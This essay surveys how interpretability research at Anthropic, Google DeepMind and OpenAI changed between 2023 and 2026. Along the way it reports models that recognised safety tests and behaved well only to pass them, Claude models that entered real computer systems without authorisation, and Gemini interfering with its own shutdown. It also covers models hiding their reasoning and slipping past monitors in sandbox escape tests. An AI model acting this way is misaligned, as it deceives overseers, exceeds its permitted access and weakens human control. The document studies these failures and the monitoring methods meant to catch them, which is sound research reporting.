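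Smith and colleagues did not consider one such result decisive. They changed their minds because other researchers had also found SAEs disappointing for steering, probing and removing knowledge from a model, while successes against proper baselines were rare and mostly in contrived settings. The findings were not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan had also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, though AxBench came from a different group, at Stanford. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, speculated that the field had put too much effort into them, and moved most of their own effort elsewhere.

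### What Google DeepMind thought it had measured wrongly

The team discussed SAEs again in December 2025, when it explained its wider change of goals. It had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to make any activation readable, which would have helped with almost everything else it wanted to do. This was reasonable to try even as a long shot, because success would have been so valuable. The team mainly regretted how it had measured its progress.

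The team had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. An SAE with no error would have been ideal but was never realistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. Six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had learned little about whether its original hope was sound. It learned much more from proxy tasks. The harmful-prompt test, for example, checked the specific prediction that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely wrong.

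*SAEBench* supports this account. It tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, some of them practical, and found that improvements on the usual measures did not reliably carry over to the practical ones. A researcher could therefore keep publishing SAEs that score better on the usual measures without making them more useful in practice.

The team said it had cut back because SAEs, though not useless, did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. It gave no figure for the right level, which would depend on what those 50 to 100 people could have done instead. That is harder to establish than the result of a probing test.

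### Good and bad reasons to join a crowd

Some of the convergence made sense. A student studying a language model's features can download Gemma Scope for free and immediately look up features on Neuronpedia. When several groups study the same SAEs, they can compare their results directly. These benefits grow with the number of users, so a group that privately doubts SAEs might still benefit from working on them.

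Shared tools even helped critics expose the method's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues took their SAEs from Gemma Scope and their concepts from Neuronpedia. If labs had kept their SAEs private, the critics would have had to pay to train their own. But much of the evidence for and against SAEs now concerns one family of fairly small models, and nobody can be sure how far it applies to others.

A group has a worse reason to converge on a method when it treats the method's popularity as evidence that it works. In early 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found few published negative results about SAEs on practical tasks, and noted that the positive studies each examined one example in detail, with baselines of varying quality. If other groups had tried SAEs, been disappointed and not reported it, newcomers would have seen many adopters and hardly any doubters, much as in the cascade model. The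 number of such groups is unknown.

The shift in opinion also looks something like a cascade breaking. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an online essay, identifies the Google DeepMind post as the apparent turning point, although AxBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues had already reported similar problems. A respected early adopter's change of mind seems to have influenced researchers more than the earlier evidence did. The cascade model predicts that followers will then return to their own judgement, yet the number of SAE papers in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues kept rising. Some of those papers were probably under way before March 2025. The researchers may also have had their own good reasons to like SAEs, and without a survey of what researchers privately believed in 2024, no one can say how many were following others rather than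 their own judgement.

### The case for keeping SAEs

Defenders of SAEs argue that these tests measured the wrong thing. A probe needs examples of the concept it is meant to find, and all three tests supplied them. Someone investigating a model that behaves strangely may not know what to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

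The Google DeepMind team largely agrees. It credits SAEs with showing that models keep track of whether they know anything about a particular person or thing, and with helping investigators uncover a hidden goal. In the team's own test on harmful prompts, SAE features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in brackets, which a probe could have used to tell them apart without detecting harm. The team removed those differences, which probably made the dense probes look better than they otherwise would have. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws in a dataset. The argument that SAEs are useful for discovery is plausible, but it has been tested less than the claims about probing and steering, partly because it is hard to write a benchmark for finding things nobody has thought of.

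Others think SAEs can still compete on known concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active on posts tagged "baseball" but rarely on others was labelled "baseball". With features chosen this way, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. The result confirms that bad labels had held SAEs back. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after screening out features with little influence on the model's output. They showed that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good one for whatever concept an engineer needs. Their approach also requires labelled data, and SAEs were originally attractive partly because they didn't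 need it.

Results elsewhere remain mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 test of making a model answer in a chosen language, in which difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not have caused the whole gap. SAEs have also spread to new subjects. The survey includes 11 studies from 2026 on speech, images and other media, compared with one from 2025. Some researchers now use SAEs as an ordinary research tool. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, uses one to study what happens inside models trained on the output of other models.

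### Later methods

The closest successors to SAEs are transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one network component from its input, again using a few active features, and a crosscoder applies the idea across several layers. Anthropic adopted these methods for its work on circuits and released the tools, so other groups again had a prominent lab to follow and free software to start with. Smith and colleagues had already doubted that methods based on SAEs would do much better than SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses an older technique, sparse coding, to find concepts more consistently, because two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

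Probes became more popular after outperforming SAEs. Like SAEs, they have had early successes that shrank in wider tests, including those of the deception probes. But mistakes about probes waste less work, because a probe is scored on a definite task and a group can find out within days that it doesn't work on new data.

Outside researchers tested natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's 2026 method for putting activations into words, against strong black-box methods within the year. The roughly comparable gap for SAEs, from *Towards Monosemanticity* to AxBench, was about 15 months.

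## How the goals of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI changed, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025 was an early sign of a larger change. In 2023, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to reverse-engineer entire networks. Google DeepMind's team publicly dropped that goal in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar but less complete change a year later. OpenAI's researchers moved toward more ambitious goals for a while, and in November 2025 published an unusually ambitious attempt to explain complete circuits.

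The teams gave scientific reasons for their choices. But the labs also had urgent new questions for them to answer, because the latest models had begun to recognise safety tests and, by the summer of 2026, to get into real computer systems without permission.

### The goals of 2023

Anthropic's team saw its work as laying a foundation. In May 2023 Olah said the team first had to solve superposition so that researchers could study features separately. They could then look for larger structures, as anatomists study hearts and lungs as well as tiny veins. The purpose of the work was safety, but Olah did not want researchers to choose projects by working backwards from safety goals. He expected them to learn more by following their own tastes, because the field still needed "a better map of the territory".

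Olah also hoped that people could do the analysis without relying on AI. He was willing to use AI if nothing else worked on large models. But a researcher who uses one AI to check another has to trust the AI doing the checking, and it might make the same mistakes as other safety methods that depend on AI.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 describes an early attempt to find features in tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 16 to 64 neurons per layer. The researchers had expected this to be easier than working on language models, but it was harder. They found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit, but couldn't tell whether the network used these as its units or the method had merely grouped similar images. They responded by switching to language models rather than adopting a more modest goal, and by January they had applied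 the method to models with billions of parameters.

Google DeepMind's early goal is known mainly from a later account. In 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues recalled that they had aimed for ambitious reverse-engineering. They hoped it would eventually make advanced AI safer, but in practice they mostly worked toward a deep, general understanding of neural networks.

OpenAI focused more on automation. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues there used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. In July, the company founded its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team planned to use automated interpretability as one of its checks. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, a few weeks before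 publishing its SAE for GPT-4.

### How a release creates a question

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. In 2025 the measured rate of misalignment fell to a suspiciously low 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues' retelling, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic wanted to release the model, but the test no longer measured its safety.

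More realistic tests would have been the obvious remedy, but they are difficult to write. The model can recognise text written by an AI, which rules out most of the cheap ways of producing them. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. They recorded activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on another like "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference:

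v = a(test) − a(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of this steering vector from each of the model's activations during the misalignment tests. This partly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the steering removed only some of the awareness, and Nanda and colleagues consider today's misalignment tests contrived in any case. They also point out that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so the steering could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal, though they don't think this happened here. Researchers can check for such side effects by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether the model misbehaves as much. Even with these doubts, the result showed that the company could not take the 0% at face value.

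The researchers did this without knowing how the model recognised a test or what it did with that information. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. The day after his team announced its change of goals, Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Using a method that puts activations into words, the researchers found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed the findings with other methods. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had started with the concept of being tested and built a vector for it. The new method could bring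 up the concept without their having to look for it.

Model releases can gradually change an interpretability team. A problem appears shortly before a deadline, the interpretability researchers solve it, and the company has reason to ask them again next time. The researchers build tools for such requests and look for colleagues who can use them. A full account of the model would also answer the question, but it would take too long to produce before a release. The audits show only what the team was asked to do and how well it did it, so the effect on staffing has to be inferred from the team's later priorities.

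Olah had early on hoped to avoid relying on AI to interpret AI, but the new natural language autoencoders do this by using two copies of the model to explain its own activations. That may be one reason the researchers took care to confirm the results by other means. Some of the researchers were also new, including Subhash Kantamneni, a lead author who had also led the 2025 study in which ordinary probes beat SAEs.

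### Google DeepMind drops reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from reverse-engineering to pragmatic work. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, including their own work, and explained why they doubted that full understanding was close.

One problem was that a network can spread features over several layers, which makes them harder to separate. Another was self-repair. When researchers switch off one component, others may compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what that component did. SAEs still left a significant error, with no sign that it would disappear. Meanwhile, the models had become harder to explain. A modern agent writes long chains of reasoning, uses tools and holds conversations, and each word it produces affects the calculations that follow. A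 complete account of how it produces one word would therefore cover only a small part of what it does.

Nanda and colleagues suspected that networks have some clear structure, which accounts for the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Interpretability had succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest. If so, partial understanding might be enough to find out why a model lied, but not to prove that it would never lie. They did not base their decision on this suspicion, and they allowed that more ambitious work might succeed with time and investment.

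Researchers also had new things to study. For years they had discussed models that recognise when they are being tested, but they had hardly seen any before 2025. They had also learned to train a model with a hidden goal and ask colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it, which let them check the colleagues' methods against a known answer. Nanda said in his talk that his team could now study far more of the problems it cared about than a year earlier. In its written account, the team said the best argument for the new approach was that it seemed to be working.

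The change affected how the team ran projects. Researchers could still start from curiosity, preferably in a setting that was likely to matter. For example, they read records of Gemini 3's training, looking for anything strange. But they set a time limit in advance, ideally two weeks, and then looked for an objective test of what they thought they had found. The test could be as simple as predicting that a change to the prompt would stop a behaviour, and then trying it.

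If researchers cannot find a test, they should try another approach or drop the project. They may extend the deadline only once, with a new time limit. The team recommends discussing the decision with someone outside the project, who will more easily see that an idea is not making progress. Work with slow experiments, such as designing a new kind of network, gets more time.

A two-week check is good at stopping weak projects, but it could also stop a strong one that is slow to show results. Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science may produce the most important insights because nobody can predict them, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They also describe a successful exception, Lindsey's team, which would experiment freely with a puzzling behaviour until it understood what was going on. Lindsey found objective tests useful for confirming a result at the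 end, but not much help along the way. Nanda and colleagues thought the team's strengths justified looser limits, but didn't expect many other teams to have those strengths.

They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were giving up. They had abandoned complete reverse-engineering but kept the goal it was meant to serve, which was to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI here means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

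### OpenAI changes the network instead

OpenAI's researchers responded differently to the difficulty of explaining ordinary networks. In an ordinary language model, each neuron is connected to many others, so even a simple behaviour can involve many interconnected parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small models with nearly all their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, forced to zero. This left each neuron with only a few connections. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with the rest of the network switched off.

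One task came from Python, a programming language in which text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one. A person can follow every step of the circuit for this task. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later in the network, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type forward, so the model can write the matching mark. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

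The main drawback is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as an ordinary model of similar ability, so nobody could build a competitive product this way. They proposed using sparse models to study small systems thoroughly, and experimented with "bridges", trained connections that translate between a sparse model's activations and an ordinary model's. A few weeks later, Nanda and colleagues acknowledged progress on models built to be interpretable, but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models. That judgement is fair for training whole models. Bridges might avoid the problem, but only if they also work on much larger networks.

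When OpenAI announced its circuits research, it said that reading a model's written reasoning was more useful at present, but that this might not last, and that understanding the model's internal calculations might eventually explain more. The company could therefore fund this ambitious project while relying on written reasoning, a black-box method, for its daily safety work. What happened to that method in 2026 matters for all three labs.

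### Incidents and investigations in 2026

In his December 2025 talk, Nanda imagined a lab discovering that its model had put a serious security hole in important monitoring code. The model might be dangerous or merely confused, and the lab would struggle to get anyone to respond properly without a rigorous explanation of what had happened. He thought interpretability researchers were well suited to provide that explanation, though few had tried.

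Anthropic needed such explanations within eight months. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, also without safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

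Anthropic blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The logs show which systems a model entered, but it is much harder to establish whether the model recognised that the systems were real or had reasoned its way to the conclusion that they were part of the test. If it was mistaken, the company may need to give it clearer information about its environment, but if it recognised the systems as real and carried on, the company needs to train it differently. More cases followed, and Anthropic's *Alignment*, a neighbouring team's web page, lists a report of 9 October on unintended actions during evaluations and the company's own use of Claude.

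When Lindsey published his update on 3 December 2026, the interpretability team had already put considerable effort into these investigations. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, rather than on understanding models fully. It also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. That aim is practical, but it requires a good theory of how models generalise to new situations.

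The July incidents probably reinforced a change that was already under way. Lindsey dates the change to the past year as a whole, so the incidents can't have started it. The Sonnet 4.5 work and the audit of Opus 4.6 both came before them.

The update still includes basic science, such as research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic has described a "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. Researchers read it with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each later number in a calculation would change if an earlier one changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a fixed way of translating a middle layer's activations into concepts.

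Some positions are noisy, however, and spoil the average. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presented an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into groups, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly learns to ignore the bad groups. On the researchers' tests, the new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The team's June notes include a new kind of SAE, so SAE research has also continued. Both projects came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, so they are weaker evidence of how the permanent staff divide their time.

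This is basic research, but it is closer to current safety needs than Olah's 2023 plan was. A tool that shows the unstated steps in a model's reasoning helps scientists curious about how models think. It would also help with monitoring, which has started to require such tools.

### Written reasoning becomes less informative

In 2025 the easiest way to find out why a model had misbehaved was often to read its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team counted this among the simple methods to try first. When Gemini interfered with its own shutdown, the team found a possible explanation in its reasoning and confirmed it by changing the prompt. However, this method works only if the model writes down the reasoning behind its behavior.

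Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute found the same trend across frontier models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

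Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If that relationship holds, labs will find the problem hard to avoid, because better pretraining is one of the main ways they improve their models.

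These two studies came too late to have caused the changes at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. But they support the worry Lindsey gives as a reason, and make it less likely that he was just rationalising a decision his company wanted. They also weaken one part of the pragmatic case Google DeepMind made in 2025, because one of the simple methods it recommended is becoming less dependable.

Labs will not necessarily return to full reverse-engineering, although researchers who favor it can fairly say that they warned against trusting what a model writes. A lab that is losing visible reasoning as its best way to monitor a model needs a replacement soon, and a probe or a readable translation of activations is much closer to being ready than a complete account of the network. Demand for white-box tools has so far grown faster than their reliability, and according to the UK institute, no other method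 can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

OpenAI is in an awkward position because its own researchers have supplied some of the best evidence that written reasoning is becoming less useful. That evidence could strengthen the case inside the company for sparse circuits or for quicker white-box tools, but its published research doesn't make clear which it prefers. At least one person behind the circuits work has left. Dan Mossing, a co-author of the 2025 paper, was working for Anthropic by May 2026, when he was listed as a co-author of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper on putting activations into words. His move from ambitious to more practical work coincided with his change of employer.

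### Which explanations fit

Scientific disappointment is well documented at Google DeepMind. The team published its poor results with SAEs in March 2025, nine months before it announced the wider change, and it said plainly that ambitious work had disappointed it. Disappointment explains less about Anthropic's change, because its researchers had admitted by January 2024 that reverse-engineering small networks was going badly and still pursued the same goal. Something else must help explain the timing of their later change. OpenAI's researchers faced many of the same technical problems and changed the network rather than the goal, so disappointment doesn't always lead to pragmatism.

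Google DeepMind's team also cited short timelines. It thought AGI might arrive in two to five years, and that these were the most important cases to prepare for. But it said it would want frequent tests of its work even if AGI were 20 years away, so by its own account the forecast only added urgency to a choice it would have made anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already set 2027 as a target for interpretability that reliably detects most problems in models when Lindsey gave a horizon of 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's horizon refers to when research should start to help with safety, not to when AGI will arrive. For example, a team investigating a break-in from the previous month would choose a short horizon whatever it believed about AGI.

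The explanation that researchers had better models to study has strong support at both labs. Nanda and colleagues list it among their reasons, and Lindsey points to real misconduct by models that needs explaining. The timing also fits, since the Sonnet 4.5 problem could hardly have arisen before models learned to recognise tests. But more interesting models should also attract ambitious researchers, because they contain more worth understanding. Deadlines favour practical tools, and each question comes with a deadline when the model belongs to the researcher's employer, whereas a university team could study the same behaviour for five years.

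Commercial pressure is the hardest explanation to test. Amodei has written that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't see how it reaches its answers, and that the law blocks its use in some mortgage decisions for the same reason. Anthropic would profit from better explanations. But the work that changed its team's priorities has little to do with mortgages, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit made a new product look worse. Google DeepMind's team denies that it changed course to prove its worth to Google. This denial is weak evidence because it comes from employees, though the team can also point to researchers outside the AI companies who had argued for much the same approach.

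If commercial pressure affects research goals, it probably does so through the release schedule. An AI company earns money from new models and wants to finish its safety checks before each release, so it values researchers more if they can help in time. This can draw researchers away from long-term projects without anyone ordering them to stop. This is an inference from how the audits worked, and neither team has stated such a motive. Lindsey does acknowledge a related motive, the need to explain misbehaviour clearly to the public, which both informs people and protects a company's reputation.

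## What interpretability is worth to an AI company

When Anthropic's researchers find out why a model misbehaved, the company can fix the model and tell the public what they found. Interpretability may also bring the company cheaper monitoring, new customers, recruits, a better reputation and some influence over policy. Some of these benefits depend on tools that work, and others mostly on people hearing about the research, so they give the company reasons to pursue different research goals. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, whose brand depends heavily on safety. Its rivals probably gain less from being known for this work.

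### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI. He thought companies might have the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He hoped eventually for a "brain scan", a general check-up that would probably reveal whether a model tended to lie, seek power or be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix any problems they found, and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working.

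A scan that finds problems nobody has thought of is close to the ambitious goal. Anthropic's more modest target for 2027 was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". A team might meet that target with many probes, each for one known problem, without understanding the whole network. Amodei didn't say how to count the problems, so it isn't clear whether "most" includes undiscovered ones.

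The date was optimistic by his own estimate. In the same essay he said he would bet strongly on reliable scans of very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more features, of which Anthropic had found only a small fraction.

In late 2026 the target of reliable detection still looked distant. When Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders, the auditor discovered the planted motive at most 15% of the time, though this was a hard test of one kind of problem. In October, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

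Anthropic was also cautious with investors that month in its Form S-1, the document a company must file with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

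### Monitoring and debugging

A company with millions of users can't pay people to read every conversation, and even an AI monitor is expensive at that scale. A probe is much cheaper because it uses activations the model has already calculated. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, or 200 billion in all. A probe on 10,000 activations adds about 20,000 operations, while a separate monitor a tenth of the model's size adds about 20 billion, a million times as many.

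False alarms reduce this saving. In the hardest test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the probe flagged 94% of lies and 3% of honest denials. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million replies were lies, the probe would catch 940 of them and wrongly flag 29,970 honest replies, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. The company could still save a lot of money by sending only the flagged replies, about 3% of the traffic, to a slower and better monitor. This doesn't require a full account of the network, so the savings give companies a reason to prefer pragmatic work.

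Debugging is harder to value. In an exercise Amodei describes, several Anthropic teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But the exercise doesn't show how much time the tools saved, or whether those teams would have failed without them.

A tool that reliably found unknown flaws could be worth far more than a cheap monitor, because a single failure could cost so much. According to Nolan, the S-1 warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei hoped that researchers who could see inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks, instead of having to discover each one by trial as they do today. That would take a much deeper understanding than a probe provides, so the largest possible savings would come from ambitious work, but they are the least certain.

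### Customers and regulators

Amodei wanted interpretability to bring in revenue as well as reduce costs. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use it commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves.

Business customers worry about whether AI is reliable. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and invented answers as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI, and 53% named privacy and security. These answers show demand for dependable products, but not necessarily for interpretability. A customer who wants fewer invented facts may be satisfied with better training or a system that looks up its sources, without ever asking what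 happened inside the model.

Besides a low error rate, a bank might need to know the worst mistake a model could make. Amodei thought better interpretability could help set limits on such mistakes. A real limit would have to cover untested inputs, which leads back to the ambitious goal. No lab can offer such a limit for a large model today. Some regulators already require companies to explain individual decisions, but much simpler methods may meet those requirements.

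A reputation for safety can also lose a company customers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes said that safety was central to Anthropic's brand and that misbehaving AI agents could damage business customers' trust. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

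### Recruits and investors

Amodei used his essay partly to recruit. He called it an ideal time to join the field, pointed readers to openings on Anthropic's team, and appealed especially to neuroscientists, who would find it much easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains. *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's account of the company, describes the argument that a lab must stay at the frontier partly so that it can hire the best alignment researchers.

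At least one recruit fits this account. The State of AI, a news site, reports that a man named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He later told the press that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. One case can't show how many researchers joined for the same reason, or how many of them cared about interpretability in particular.

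Ambitious research probably helps a company recruit more than applied work does. Amodei stresses that interpretability resembles basic science, and Google DeepMind's team thought that many researchers found curiosity-driven work the most appealing. But release deadlines and investigations influence what researchers do once they join, so a company can attract people who hope to understand a mind and then employ them to check its next product.

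The company also mentions interpretability in its appeals to investors. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) quotes the announcement of a May 2026 funding round, in which Anthropic said the money would support safety and interpretability research, more computing power and the growth of its products. Interpretability may get little of that money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz analyzed the finances in the S-1 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

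### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's best-known interpretability demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, the model with the amplified bridge feature. The company briefly let the public chat with it in 2024, and Amodei calls it the most memorable use of the method. People who would never read a paper on SAEs could see that researchers had found a concept inside the model and strengthened its effect.

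The altered model was good evidence that the researchers could locate the concept of the bridge. Instructing the model to keep mentioning the bridge would have had much the same effect, but it would not have shown that they could. The demonstration was also good publicity for the company, though it made no product safer.

Interpretability projects get more publicity when they are easy to see and enjoy. A chatbot with a strange obsession attracts more attention than a probe that catches 94% of lies, and a replication of an earlier experiment attracts almost none. This gives ambitious research some protection, because a striking discovery about how a model thinks can improve the company's image years before it has a practical use. But a discovery that later turns out to be wrong can bring the same publicity.

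### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents safety as part of the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders will also hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders couldn't easily make the company drop research that earns no money.

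The filing also describes safety research as exposed to the risks it is supposed to reduce. In the passages Nolan quotes, Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. White-box tools would be valuable if researchers could use them without trusting the model they are investigating. But if Claude also does much of the interpretability research, they would be relying on one AI to check another, which Olah hoped to avoid.

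Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its SEC filing to risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got round them before. The State of AI argues that such statements deserve more weight than the company's earlier warnings, because it is legally liable for what it tells investors. A company also has a selfish reason to list every danger, since investors will find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company sounds more normal.

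### Influence on policy

Amodei used the urgency of interpretability to argue for two policies. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed any law requiring companies to scan their models, because the methods were too immature for anyone to know what it should require. He also wanted the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years would let democratic countries spend some of that time improving interpretability before they built the most powerful systems.

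Both policies would suit Anthropic, which already publishes long safety reports and competes with Chinese developers. Amodei was open about his long support for export controls and thought both policies were good ideas even without interpretability, which gave him another argument for them. Interpretability also supports the company's basic strategy, because the hope of understanding AI in time makes it easier to defend building more of it.

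In October 2026, in a public reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic had played a key role in passing California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply in full. Amodei's statement is evidence of the company's influence, but not evidence that its interpretability research persuaded any legislators.

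Better explanations of a model's behaviour could matter in disputes with lawmakers. Calvin criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a badly configured test explained its models' break-ins better than misaligned goals did. The company later retreated from that claim, and in its published account of the incidents it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning. A company has an interest in blaming the test environment. An analysis of how the models represented their situation could help establish what caused the break-ins, especially if outsiders could check it.

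### The charge of safety-washing

Critics use "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean visible safety work that reassures the public without reducing the danger. Anthropic can benefit from such reassurance even if its researchers are sincere. A voter or customer who reads that a lab can trace its model's thoughts may assume the lab has the model under control.

Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, contains some of the best evidence for the charge. In the latest version of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk, and it added a second, weaker set of rules with no binding limits on how it uses models internally. Meanwhile, it has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks. If these complaints are fair, Anthropic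 loosened its promises while its safety research stayed prominent.

Amodei replied that Anthropic needed flexibility and had made other choices that hurt it considerably. He mentioned strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the quarrel with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices hurt the company, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

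As he summarises them, neither list mentions interpretability, perhaps because it is too cheap to prove much about a company's intentions. A team of 100 interpretability researchers at $1 million each would cost a lab $100 million a year, excluding computing power. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so the team would cost a little over half a day's revenue. A careless company could easily afford the same team for the sake of its image.

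A better test of sincerity is whether a company acts on an unwelcome result. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is partial evidence of this, because the researchers showed that a perfect safety score was misleading. Cancelling a profitable release because of an interpretability finding would be stronger evidence. The criticism is also incomplete, because Calvin's list shows that Anthropic loosened its commitments, but not that interpretability research made the public or lawmakers more willing to accept this.

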